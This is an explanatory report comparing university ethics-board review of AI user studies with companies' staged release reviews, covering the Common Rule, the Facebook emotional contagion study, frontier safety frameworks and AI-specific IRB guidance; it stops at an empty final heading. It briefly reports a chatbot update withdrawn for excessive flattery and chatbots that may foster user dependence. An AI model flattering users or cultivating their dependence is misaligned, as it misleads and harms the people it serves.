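# Ethics review of user studies and staged releases of AI systems

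## Two kinds of review: studies on people and releases of models

A university that wants to test a chatbot on 500 volunteers normally has to submit its plan to an ethics board, a committee that reviews research on people before it starts. A company that wants to switch millions of users to a new version of the same chatbot makes that decision itself. The software can be identical, and wrong advice about a medicine is as dangerous to an app user as to a study volunteer. But if the new version seriously harmed one user in 10,000, the university would most likely see no cases among its 500 volunteers, while a company with ten million users would have about 1,000.

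Both the study and the switch test an AI system on people. A user study is any study that observes or changes what people experience when they use such a system, whether a university or a company runs it. When an ethics board reviews a user study, it applies rules that come from medicine. Americans call this board an institutional review board (IRB), and many other countries call it a research ethics committee. Release review, which comes from software engineering, is a company's internal process for deciding whether a model may be released to more people or for new uses.

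A/B tests fall between the two kinds of review. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives users different versions of a product and compares the results, such as how long each group keeps chatting. This is a randomized experiment on people, the same design a university study might use, but companies treat it as product development and rarely send it to an ethics board. Whether they have to depends largely on how the law defines research and on who funds or regulates the work.

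### Where ethics boards come from

Abuses in medical research led to the modern ethics board. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 set standards for judging doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. In the United States, researchers in the Tuskegee syphilis study watched the disease run its course in poor rural Black men and withheld an effective treatment long after it had become generally available. The National Research Act of July 1974 set up a national commission to identify the principles that should govern research on people. The commission presented them in the Belmont Report, named after the conference centre where it met to draft it, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

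The Belmont Report rests on three principles, each of which leads to a practical requirement. Respect for persons means that people decide for themselves what happens to them, and that those who cannot fully do so are protected. This principle requires informed consent, which means that participants must receive the relevant information, understand it, and agree without pressure. Researchers may withhold some information only if the study could not work otherwise, the withheld part carries no more than minimal risk, and they have a plan to tell participants afterwards where appropriate.

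Beneficence is the duty to avoid harm and to maximize the balance of benefit over harm, so someone has to set out a study's risks and benefits systematically before it begins. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits. The commission had in mind the poor ward patients of the nineteenth century, who served as research subjects while private patients got most of the improved care. A chatbot study that recruited only from a homeless shelter, because the residents were easy to reach, would be unjust even if they had all consented freely.

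The binding rules began slightly before the principles, in May 1974, and at first covered only research funded by the federal health department. The National Academies' *Protecting Participants and Facilitating Social and Behavioral Sciences Research* sets their text beside the 1981 and 1991 versions. The 1991 version became known as the Common Rule because many federal departments adopted it together. Its present text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), has applied to most new studies since January 2019.

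### What a board does with an application

Under the Common Rule, a review board must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are scientific, one whose main concerns are nonscientific, and one who has no tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may answer questions about it but takes no other part in the review.

The researchers with the 500 volunteers would send this board their research plan and consent form. Someone then decides how much review the study needs. Some low-risk studies are exempt from the rules, some need only one experienced reviewer, and the rest go to a full meeting. The decision depends largely on whether the study has minimal risk, which means that the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations.

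That definition is ambiguous. CTSpedia's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"* asks whether it refers to the daily life of healthy people or of the people the study will enrol. For seriously ill patients, daily life may include bone marrow biopsies, so a standard based on their lives could give them less protection than healthy volunteers. The same ambiguity affects chatbot studies. A month of daily conversations with a chatbot is ordinary for people who already spend hours a day talking to one, but not for people who never have.

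At a full meeting, the members check that the study meets every criterion on a list. The design must be sound and must not expose people to needless risk. The remaining risk must be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge. The researchers must choose participants fairly, and they must obtain and document consent unless the rules allow a waiver. Where appropriate, the plan must also include ways to monitor the incoming data for signs of harm and to keep it confidential. For the chatbot study, the plan might specify who can read the transcripts and what happens when a volunteer tells the chatbot about suicidal thoughts.

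The board then votes at a meeting that must include a majority of its members, one of them a nonscientist, and approval takes a majority of those present. The board can approve the study, require changes first, or refuse. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and let the researchers respond. University officials may stop an approved study, but they may not let one proceed without the board's approval. After approval, researchers must bring proposed changes to the board before making them, unless a participant is in immediate danger, and the board can suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm.

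### Where release review comes from

Release review grew out of the habits of software companies, not out of a scandal or a founding document. Companies learned to give a new version to a small share of users first, watch for crashes and complaints, and widen access if nothing broke. If something did break, they returned users to the earlier version (a rollback). Security teams also began to look, before launch, for ways an attacker could abuse the product. In a staged release of an AI system, the company likewise gives access in steps, each to more people or with fewer restrictions, and decides before each step whether to go ahead. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, OpenAI (2023) credited its "practical experience with iterative deployment" for improvements in its safety work.

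That policy is a frontier safety framework, a newer layer of release review in which a laboratory writes down how it will test its most advanced models for severe risks and how it will respond to the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares these policies and traces their history. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first policy appeared that September. When METR published the first edition of its comparison in 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own. Four more joined them later, and by December 2025 twelve policies were public.

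Most of these policies depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a laboratory says it will require stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Safeguards are measures that reduce the chance of harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, limiting who gets access, and protecting it from theft. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve policies, but capability thresholds and conditions for halting a deployment in only nine each. These counts cover what companies have written, so they are poor evidence of how any particular release decision went.

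At OpenAI, the company's leadership makes the release decision, rather than a board by vote. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group reads one report on what a model can do and another on the safeguards, judges the risk that remains, and makes a recommendation to the leadership. Review also begins before the public gets access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate protections for research, internal use and external deployment.

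Release review is no longer entirely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document explaining how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice. Companies still do much of the testing themselves, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026. In September, six of them had signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the steps in it were voluntary (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

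### Whom each review protects

An ethics board mainly checks whether a study treats its participants properly, while a release review mainly checks whether a model will hurt users or third parties, such as the victims of a cyberattack. Either can do its job well and still miss harms that the other would have looked for.

Under US rules (45 CFR 46.111(a)(2)), the board weighs risks to participants against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge that the study should yield. But it should not count the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge, such as effects on public policy. The board therefore counts the knowledge in a study's favour without counting what people later do with it against the study.

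Suppose the university's study shows which phrasings let a chatbot change voters' minds. The board will check that the 500 volunteers consented and that the researchers debrief them. A political campaign could apply the finding to ten million voters, but the board's remit does not cover that. A method that moves one vote in a hundred could decide a close election even if it does little to any single volunteer.

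There is a decent case for the limit, since a handful of people at a university have no special skill in forecasting politics, and a board that could weigh policy effects might block studies because its members disliked the likely conclusions. The Belmont commission took a broader view of risk, however. It counted risks to families and to society, and said only that risks to the participant "will normally carry special weight", according to the text HHS publishes. In a footnote, it declined to set policy on social experimentation and left the problem to a successor body. The present rules also cover third parties to some extent, since boards must have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks to participants "or others". But that duty applies once a study is under way, and it gives the board no general permission to weigh distant consequences beforehand.

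The frameworks for release reviews, by contrast, concentrate on severe harm, most often from biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, so they can miss smaller or slower harms to the person using the system. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the April 2025 version no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Coverage varies by company. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind's policy includes harmful manipulation, while NVIDIA's includes both manipulation and large-scale unlawful discrimination.

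Besides applying the frameworks, companies test for abusive content, misleading information and similar everyday problems, but these tests also have gaps. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops, according to Business Standard. A test that lasts one exchange could easily miss a user who grows dependent on a chatbot over three months. A release review also gives companies no built-in reason to ask whether the people they try the system on have agreed to it, which is the first question an ethics board asks.

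The company also has a stake in the outcome of the review and can change the standard. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not rise. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, after its model Astra had come close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. Revision can make the rules stricter, and knowledge of these risks does change quickly, but an ethics board cannot rewrite the Common Rule in response to lower standards at another university.

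### The problem of speed

Ethics boards would struggle to review model releases in time, even if they had the right expertise and remit. The Common Rule sets no deadline for a decision, and a full review has to wait for a meeting. If a board meets once a month, an application that just misses one meeting waits about four weeks for its first hearing, and a request for changes can add to the delay. Simple studies can go through a much faster review, but a new model with uncertain risks is unlikely to qualify.

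AI laboratories work on a different schedule. An organiser of a 2025 trial that tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology wrote for METR that the gap between the end of training and the planning of deployment is usually "days or few weeks". The Decoder also noted 2025 reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

One response is to require a delay, as annawang (2026) proposes in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. After registering a version of a model with an auditor, a developer would be legally required to wait at least ten days, possibly rising to ninety, before its own staff could use that version for anything except safety testing. The auditor could shorten the wait in an emergency, for example if the developer needed a corrected model to counter one that was already causing damage. Ten days would give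 testers time they may not have now, but it would be too short for a board that meets monthly unless the board had reviewed most of the plan before the model existed.

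## Which experiments and releases are reviewed

Most company experiments don't have to go before an ethics board. In the United States, a test needs board review under the Common Rule only if it counts as research, it involves human subjects, and a federal agency or the institution's own policy brings it under the rule.

### The legal test

HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The definition covers testing and evaluation, even when the work is part of a programme that nobody calls research, so labelling an experiment a product test does not by itself exempt it. The rule has no exclusion for product development. Its four exclusions are journalism and similar scholarship about specific people, public health surveillance, criminal investigation, and national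 security operations.

The word "generalizable" is hard to interpret, and the rule doesn't define it. A company that tests whether its users click a blue button more often than a green one probably learns only about its own app, while one that tests whether flattery from a chatbot makes people overconfident learns something about people. But many experiments could serve either purpose, and the definition depends on what the experimenters designed the study to do. An intention to publish is good evidence of a general purpose, though the rule doesn't mention publication.

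A study involves human subjects if the investigator obtains information about living people in either of two ways. The first is to intervene or interact with them and use or analyse the resulting information. The rule counts any manipulation of a person's environment for research purposes as an intervention, so changing the answers a chatbot gives to half its users would qualify even if the researchers never learned anyone's name. The second is to obtain or use private information that the investigator can readily link to a particular person, such as chat logs with account names. A researcher who receives only anonymous totals from someone else's experiment is therefore not conducting a study that involves human subjects.

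The Common Rule applies to research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, if that department has adopted the rule. Many universities apply it to all their research on people, whoever funds it, according to Social Science Space's *On the ethics of Facebook and drawing the right conclusions* (2014). Companies have no general duty to do the same, although state or foreign law may impose separate requirements.

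Suppose a company gives a random half of its users a warmer, chattier version of its chatbot and compares how long the two groups spend talking to it over a month. The test is plainly systematic, but the company could argue that it only wants to choose between two versions of its product, in which case the test may not be research. That argument is much weaker if its staff also want to know how a warm manner affects loneliness and plan to write a paper about it. The users would then also be human subjects, because the company manipulated their environment to study them. But the Common Rule still doesn't apply if the company pays for the test itself and no federal department regulates the test.

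A university that ran exactly the same experiment with a private donor's money would, in most cases, have to send it to its board.

### The Facebook emotional contagion study

The best-known experiment that this gap left without ethics review ran from January 11 to 18, 2012. Facebook altered the News Feed, its main stream of friends' posts, for 689,003 people. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. They wanted to know whether people pick up emotions from text alone, without meeting or talking to the writer. Facebook also had a commercial reason to ask, because studies in 2011 had suggested that friends' cheerful posts made people feel bad.

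The researchers ran two parallel experiments on people who used Facebook in English. In one, they hid some posts containing positive words, and in the other, some posts containing negative words. Software classified the posts by looking for words on a list, so no researcher read them. Each post of the targeted kind had between a 10% and a 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out of the feed at a given viewing. It might still appear at another viewing, and it always remained on the page of the friend who posted it.

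Each experiment had its own control group, whose members had posts hidden at random. The groups had to be separate because positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts and negative words in only 22.4%. Hiding a tenth of the positive posts therefore removed about 4.7% of the feed, while hiding a tenth of the negative ones removed about 2.2%. A single control group would not have separated the effect of seeing less emotion from the effect of seeing fewer posts.

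About 155,000 people in each condition posted during the week, which gave the researchers more than three million posts to analyse. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in people's own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it hid negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words altogether.

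These effects are tiny. The largest was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ from one another. Word counts are also a weak measure of mood, since a post that says "not happy" contains a positive word. But a small average effect can include a larger effect on a few people, and the study measured only the words people used, so it couldn't show whether anyone became seriously distressed. According to Social Science Space, even a small effect could, at Facebook's scale, affect hundreds of thousands of users a day.

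Nobody asked the 689,003 people whether they wanted to take part. Kramer and colleagues wrote that the study was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which every user accepts when opening an account, and that accepting it constituted informed consent. This claim is hard to reconcile with the Belmont Report's idea of consent, because a user who accepted a general data policy could not have known about this experiment or declined to join it.

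### Why Cornell's board did not review it

Hancock was a professor at Cornell University and Guillory was his doctoral student at the time, so Cornell's ethics board might have reviewed the study. The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) collects the statements about what happened. According to Cornell, Facebook had conducted the research independently, and Hancock had access only to results, never to the underlying data. The board concluded that he was not directly engaged in research on people and that no review was necessary.

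This was defensible on a narrow reading of the definitions. Facebook carried out the intervention and held the data, and the Cornell researchers saw neither names nor individual records. But the paper credits all three authors with designing the research, while Cornell described its researchers' early role as "initial discussions". If they helped decide what to do to users, they took part in what ethics boards exist to examine, even if Facebook carried out the intervention.

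The journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), required approval from the authors' ethics board. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper, told a reporter that the authors had said Cornell's board approved the study. She had chaired such a board for a decade and thought the journal should not second-guess one, so the journal relied on Cornell. But Cornell's board had only decided that it did not need to review the experiment, because Facebook had run it independently. Facebook had only its own internal practices, so no ethics board judged whether the experiment itself was acceptable.

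In July 2014 the journal published an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers, but did not retract the paper. Verma (2014), in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, confirmed that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule and that the rule did not prevent the authors from using Facebook's data. But he called it "a matter of concern" that the company's methods might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

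James Grimmelmann, the legal scholar behind The Laboratorium, uses the harsher term "IRB laundering" for arrangements like the study's, in which academics avoid board review by letting a corporate partner run the experiment. Schroeder (2016) likewise argued that such collaborations can avoid the requirements for federally funded research, and that private companies should no longer set their own standards. Grimmelmann's term suggests intent, and the public statements don't establish that anyone at Cornell set out to avoid review, but the loophole lets researchers bypass review whether or not they mean to.

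### Review inside companies

Facebook responded by building its own review process. In *Research at Facebook*, published in October 2014, Schroepfer, then the company's chief technology officer, conceded that it should have considered ways to answer the question without an experiment, and that a wider and more senior group should have reviewed the plan. Under the new guidelines, a study would get an enhanced review before it started if it focused on a particular group, such as people of a certain age, if it dealt with deeply personal content, such as emotions, or if it was a collaboration with academics. The contagion study would have met two of these conditions.

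By 2016, Facebook sent every research proposal to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics (Jackman, 2016, *Research review at Facebook*). The lead could quickly approve routine work, such as a test of a button's colour, but had to send sensitive studies to a group of five experts in research, ethics, law and policy. The group weighed benefits to users and to general knowledge against risks such as harm to vulnerable people, and all five had to agree before the research could begin.

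In one respect this was stricter than a university board, which needs only a majority. But unlike such a board, the group had no outside member. All five reviewers worked for Facebook, and the company declined to name them, according to the Benton Institute. They could consult outside experts, but those experts had no vote. The process also depended heavily on the research lead, because studies the lead considered routine never reached the group.

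It's unclear whether the group still exists. The most detailed later account, from a former researcher at Facebook's parent company, Meta, describes a very different kind of review. Sattizahn (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that company lawyers reviewed research on sensitive subjects, including harm to children, at every stage. He said that they blocked whole studies because having the knowledge would be "risky" for Meta, and that after 2021 they edited the results of nearly every report he published internally.

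Meta denied that lawyers could approve or reject projects or that they ever edited results, and said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Savage (2025), in separate answers to the committee, includes Meta's position that there is nothing controversial about lawyers advising researchers. Sattizahn was one of six current and former employees who gave sworn declarations and, he says, thousands of pages of documents. His account therefore deserves weight, though Meta still disputes it.

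If he is right, the review protected Meta from its own findings. An ethics board is meant to stop studies that could hurt their participants. Stopping a study because it might show that a product hurts people is nearly the opposite, since it leaves those people exposed to the harm and keeps everyone else from learning about it.

Microsoft's programme is better documented. Microsoft Research set it up in 2013, before the Facebook controversy, and Tsai (2015), in *Disrupting IRB*, described its submission system for web researchers. Since 2017 the programme has also supported a federally registered ethics board. Microsoft Research's *Ethics Review Program & IRB* describes the programme as active and cites a report from 2025, so it was probably still running then. The programme serves teams that do academic research, so it seems not to cover a Microsoft product team that compares two versions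 of an assistant only to decide which to ship.

### The dispute over consent

Some scholars think the outrage over Facebook's experiment was mostly a mistake. In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, Michelle Meyer defends an argument she made in the newspaper with Christopher Chabris. Companies constantly change their products for everyone at once, on a hunch, and few people object. But if a company gives the change to a random half of its users and checks what happens, people feel it has treated them as guinea pigs. Meyer calls this the A/B illusion.

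Meyer's main example is a chief executive who wonders whether employees would save more for retirement if a letter told them what colleagues their age were saving. The executive could send everyone the old letter or everyone the new one, but either way she would never know whether the new letter helps. Meyer argues that if both choices are acceptable, it should also be acceptable to assign the letters at random and compare the results. Asking for consent first would ruin the test, because employees who knew about the comparison would behave differently.

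The argument is persuasive for AI systems. Suppose a company suspects that a warmer chatbot makes some lonely users more dependent on it. If the company switches everyone to the warmer version, it may never be able to separate the effect of the change from other events in those users' lives. A randomized test would expose half as many people and could reveal the harm. Meyer even says that a company with inconclusive evidence that its product hurts users may be failing in its duty if it doesn't investigate.

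However, she defends only low-risk tests that study how a practice affects the people subject to it, and only where asking for consent would spoil the result. She also wants someone other than the researchers to review such tests first, and she thinks the researchers at Facebook and Cornell should have sought review voluntarily and told users afterwards. Her argument would give little support to a test that measured only how long people chatted with the warmer bot, because the company would learn nothing about dependence.

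Meyer believes the illusion is widespread. She and her colleagues tested this in experiments published in PNAS in 2019, but some later replications disagree with their findings. Her ethical argument doesn't depend on how widespread the illusion is, because it would be odd to forbid a coin flip between two policies that a company may freely impose, even if most people didn't mind the coin flip.

The critics' better objections concern power and secrecy. Ryan Calo, replying to Meyer, pointed out that firms sometimes experiment to extract more money from their customers, and that people can't tell which A/B tests are harmless just because some are. He favours review boards for experiments on consumers. Mary Gray reminded Meyer how bad it can be to be the subject of an experiment. Meyer answers that a company already has this power when it imposes untested changes, so vulnerable users have as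 much to fear from the changes as from the tests.

That answer is right about power, but it doesn't address secrecy. When a change reaches everyone, users can see it, discuss it and complain about it. In an A/B test, each person sees one version and can't tell that another exists, and only the company learns which did more harm. Meyer accepts part of this point, saying that companies should sometimes publish what they find, especially if they decide to change nothing.

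*Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics* notes that social media experiments can raise problems of consent and deception even when researchers act in good faith and have an ethics committee's approval. University researchers have also tested AI systems on people without their knowledge, as a University of Zurich team did with AI-written comments on Reddit.

### What triggers a release review

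A company that reviews its own releases has to decide which changes are big enough to need review. The crude option is to review everything. Meta came close to this for years. According to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, human assessors had to approve updates to Meta's apps before they could reach billions of users. Privacy reviews became mandatory after the company's 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law.

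In the spring of 2025, internal documents showed that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet. The team would confirm for itself that it had met them. Human review would no longer be the default, and the product team would decide whether to ask for it.

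Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. The documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, thought some streamlining was reasonable. But he warned that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges their teams partly on how fast they launch products. He also said that such self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

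Meta's *Privacy progress* describes a committee of independent directors that oversees privacy and product compliance. The committee meets at least once a quarter, so it can check whether the system as a whole works but is unlikely to catch a particular bad update before launch.

Frontier AI laboratories' safety frameworks instead call for review when a model might have become dangerously capable. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to every frontier model that the company plans to release, and also to AI agents that only its own staff use, if they are a substantial advance in capability. It can also apply to a significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as publishing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Smaller updates are covered if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. OpenAI's later rewrite may have changed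 these details.

These triggers make sense for bioweapons and cyberattacks, but a change can matter a lot to users without making a model more capable. A new personality, a longer memory or different hidden instructions could make a chatbot more flattering or harder to stop talking to without changing its score on a test of hacking skill. OpenAI withdrew such an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too flattering. Companies run other checks on these updates, but a framework for severe risks gives them no reason to hold a full review.

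Another weakness, implied by the word "unexpectedly", is that someone has to decide whether an update is minor before the company has run the tests that would show whether it is. Developers can run a few quick checks first, and they usually have a fair idea of what they changed. But the people making this judgment often want to ship the update, and if they wrongly call it minor, it skips the full review that might have caught the mistake.

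University researchers have much less freedom than companies to change a study, since their ethics board normally has to approve changes in advance. Applying that rule to every software update would create too much paperwork for a company, and most updates are trivial.

Small changes can still add up. If a model succeeds at 30% of the steps in a dangerous task and ten updates each raise that figure by one percentage point, the model reaches 40%, even though each gain would look like noise when compared with the previous version. A company could catch this with fairly little effort by comparing each update with the last fully reviewed version instead of the version it replaces.

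## How an ethics board reviews a study with an AI system

American institutions sort research on people into three tiers: exempt, expedited and full review. The tier depends mostly on what happens to the participants, not on how advanced the software is, so one study of a chatbot may be exempt while another study of the same chatbot needs full review.

### The three tiers

An exempt study is still research on people, but it fits one of several categories that free it from most of the Common Rule. Anonymous surveys of adults are a typical example. According to the University of Minnesota's *IRB Performance & Metrics* (2026), experienced staff there decide whether a study is exempt, and they made 902 exempt determinations in 2025.

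Expedited review is for studies that carry no more than minimal risk and use methods on a federal list, which includes interviews, surveys and much research on behaviour. At Minnesota, at least one board member reviews the application. Under the Common Rule, that reviewer can approve the study or require changes, but only the full board can refuse it. All other studies, including any with more than minimal risk, go to a meeting of the full board.

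Several institutions publish how long each tier of review takes. The table uses figures from the University of Michigan's *U-M HRPP Metrics* (2025), Mount Sinai's *ISMMS 2024 Annual Dashboard Report* and a quarterly report from Indiana University, which also lists 2022 medians for accredited research programmes.

| Median days for a new study | Exempt | Expedited | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, health and behavioural boards, fiscal 2025 | 10.5 | 33 | 55 |
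| Michigan, medical boards, fiscal 2025 | 14 | 27 | 57 |
| Indiana, range over three quarters of fiscal 2025 | 9–13 | 17–22.5 | 14–39 |
| Mount Sinai, 2024 | – | 62 | 59 |
| Accredited programmes, 2022 | 10 | 18 | 42 |

The Michigan figures are averages of four quarterly medians. They also include the time researchers spend fixing their applications, so incomplete applications make the board look slower than it is.

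An exempt determination usually takes about two weeks or less, but the times for expedited and full-board review overlap. At Mount Sinai, the median expedited study took three days longer than the median full-board study. Times also vary from year to year. Full review by Michigan's health and behavioural boards took 157.5 days in fiscal 2022, almost three times as long as in 2025. A researcher who redesigns a study to avoid full-board review may therefore save a month or no time at all.

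### The exemption for benign behavioural interventions

The exemption that matters most for chatbot experiments covers "benign behavioral interventions". These are brief, harmless and painless things researchers do with consenting adults to study how they think or behave. Examples in the Social Security Administration's copy of the Common Rule include playing an online game, solving puzzles in a noisy room, and deciding how to split a small sum of money with someone else.

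HHS (2017) published a federal advisory committee's recommendations on how to apply the exemption. Under these recommendations, which are not law, the whole intervention should take no more than a few hours and happen on a single day, though researchers may collect data for longer. They may record what participants say or write and may film them, but may not attach sensors to them. A study that used sensors to measure people's heart rates while they argued with a chatbot would therefore not be exempt.

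The researchers must also protect privacy. They can record the data so that nobody can readily identify the participants, or show that a leak would not put anyone in legal trouble or harm their finances, job or reputation. If neither is possible, a board member must do a limited review of the privacy protections.

Deception is allowed only if participants agree to it in advance. The researchers don't have to explain the deception, but they must say that they will withhold something or mislead participants about the study's nature or purpose. In one of the committee's examples of an exempt study, restaurant customers agree to fill in a survey and are told that they will learn some details only afterwards. The researchers then randomly vary whether the bill suggests a tip.

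A second example fails even though the participants agree to be misled. Students use a simulated dating app, and a researcher posing as a possible date rejects each of them. The committee expected many of the students to feel shame or humiliation, so the intervention is not benign. The same reasoning would rule out a chatbot that insults people to see how they react, even in a ten-minute session.

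### Approval criteria and consent waivers

An expedited study has to meet the same criteria as one that goes to a full board meeting. In August 2025, the University of Washington issued guidance that applies these criteria to AI. The guidance covers only studies that are led by the university's medical school and recruit the university's patients or use their data, but most of its questions would suit any chatbot study.

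- **Minimized risk.** The board checks what the researchers will do about misleading outputs, performance that changes over time, and people relying on the system too much.
- **Reasonable risk.** The board weighs the harm that the AI could do to a patient against its possible benefits to patients and to medical care more broadly.
- **Fair selection.** The board considers who takes part, and whether biased data or a biased design could exclude some groups or harm them more than others.
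- **Informed consent, with a record of it.** Participants should learn what the AI does in the study, what its limits are, and whether it keeps learning as they use it.
- **Monitoring.** The board checks that the researchers can detect and limit harm from errors, bias or unexpected behaviour.
- **Privacy.** The board looks at the privacy and security measures in the AI system's design, testing and operation.

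The Common Rule requires extra safeguards when some participants, such as children or people with impaired judgment, are likely to be vulnerable to pressure.

Under 45 CFR 46.116(f), a board can waive consent, or let researchers leave out part of the usual information, only if the study carries no more than minimal risk and could not practicably be done otherwise. If the study uses identifiable information, it must also be impracticable to do it without that information in identifiable form. The waiver or omission must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and where appropriate, the researchers must tell participants more afterwards.

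Most disputes are about the practicability condition, because researchers can easily confuse "impracticable" with "inconvenient". Someone who wants to analyse two million old chat logs has a good case, since finding every user would be nearly impossible. A researcher testing a new chatbot on 200 students in a laboratory has almost no case, unless knowing the purpose would change how the students behave. Even then, the researcher could usually hide the purpose and still ask the students to take part.

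### What an AI system adds

An ethics board can read every question in a survey before anyone answers it, but it can't read everything a chatbot will say, so it has to approve a range of likely behaviour. To help the board judge that range, UMass Lowell's *Human Subjects Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* asks researchers for the instructions they give the model, the results of earlier tests, and an explanation of what will happen if the system produces something "concerning, inaccurate, unsafe, or nonsensical".

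The model can also change while the study is running. A vendor may update it, or the researchers may rewrite its instructions after a few complaints. UMass Lowell asks for the exact version and whether it is locked, and suggests pausing enrolment after a material change. These steps make sense for science as well as safety, because a trial that switches models partway through has tested two products. But a researcher who relies on a consumer app often can't lock the version and might not hear about an update.

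Reliance is harder to handle because a system that works well can cause it. Someone who gets good advice from a chatbot for a month may stop checking it, or stop asking friends. UMass Lowell recommends warnings and independent professional review to reduce misplaced trust. These measures suit a tool that suggests a diagnosis but do little for someone who has become attached to a companion chatbot. Researchers would need to measure that attachment during the study and plan what happens when access ends.

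Some participants will tell the chatbot about abuse or suicidal thoughts, even in studies that aren't about mental health. UMass Lowell wants researchers to state whether a qualified person will review high-risk conversations and how quickly. If researchers read the transcripts once a month, they may learn about an emergency weeks after it happened, even though the participant reasonably assumed that someone was monitoring the conversation.

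Most researchers use a company's model, so participants' words go to that company. The board needs to know what the company keeps, who can read it, and whether it will train future models on it. The University of Pennsylvania's *Responsibilities of Researchers Using AI Technology* (2026) tells researchers not to assume that generative AI tools are private, even if the vendor doesn't currently train on what users type. UMass Lowell adds that a consent form should not promise protections that the researchers can't verify. A form that says "The company will delete your conversations" makes such a promise unless the contract guarantees deletion and someone can check that it happens.

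A chatbot that gives health advice may also come under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Sleep tips for healthy students probably count as general wellness, but the same chatbot may be a medical device if researchers test whether it can detect depression, even if they call it "educational." If the device poses a significant risk, the FDA must approve the study before it begins. The FDA's requirements are separate from the ethics board's review tier, so UMass Lowell warns researchers not to use a "minimal risk" rating to decide what the FDA requires.

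### Eto's decision tree and staged framework

Tamiko Eto, who has directed research operations for the Mayo Clinic's ethics review programme, has built some of the main tools for reviewing AI studies. Rutgers' *AI in Human Subjects Research* lists among the sources for its guidance her September 2022 decision tree for choosing the level of review. PRIM&R, a professional association for people who work in research ethics, describes a reviewer checklist and a decision tree for deciding whether a study is exempt, both of which she designed for medical and non-medical research.

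Her later framework, in *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026), sorts studies by how far the AI system has developed. It proposes matching the review to that stage and to the project's potential effect on people. Washington based its guidance largely on an earlier version of this framework and on the MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025).

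Suppose a hospital wants software that spots sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from patient records. In the first stage, discovery, researchers look for patterns, mostly in old data. In the second stage, translation, they test how well the software performs without letting it influence anyone's care. Washington usually gives both stages expedited review. In the third stage, deployment, doctors see the warnings and may act on them, so the study is more likely to need review by the full board. The board reviews one stage at a time, and the researchers must submit a new application or a modification before they move to the next.

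Reviewing the project in stages is sensible, because a board that reviewed all of it at the start would have to judge the risks of a bedside tool before the researchers knew whether it worked. But the framework fits a commercial chatbot poorly. Millions of people may already be using the chatbot when a psychologist decides to study it, and the study may have nothing to do with health care. Under Washington's scheme, review becomes stricter mainly when a system affects treatment, which gives a board little help in assessing the risk that a month of conversations might make someone lonelier.

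### The MIT and OpenAI trial

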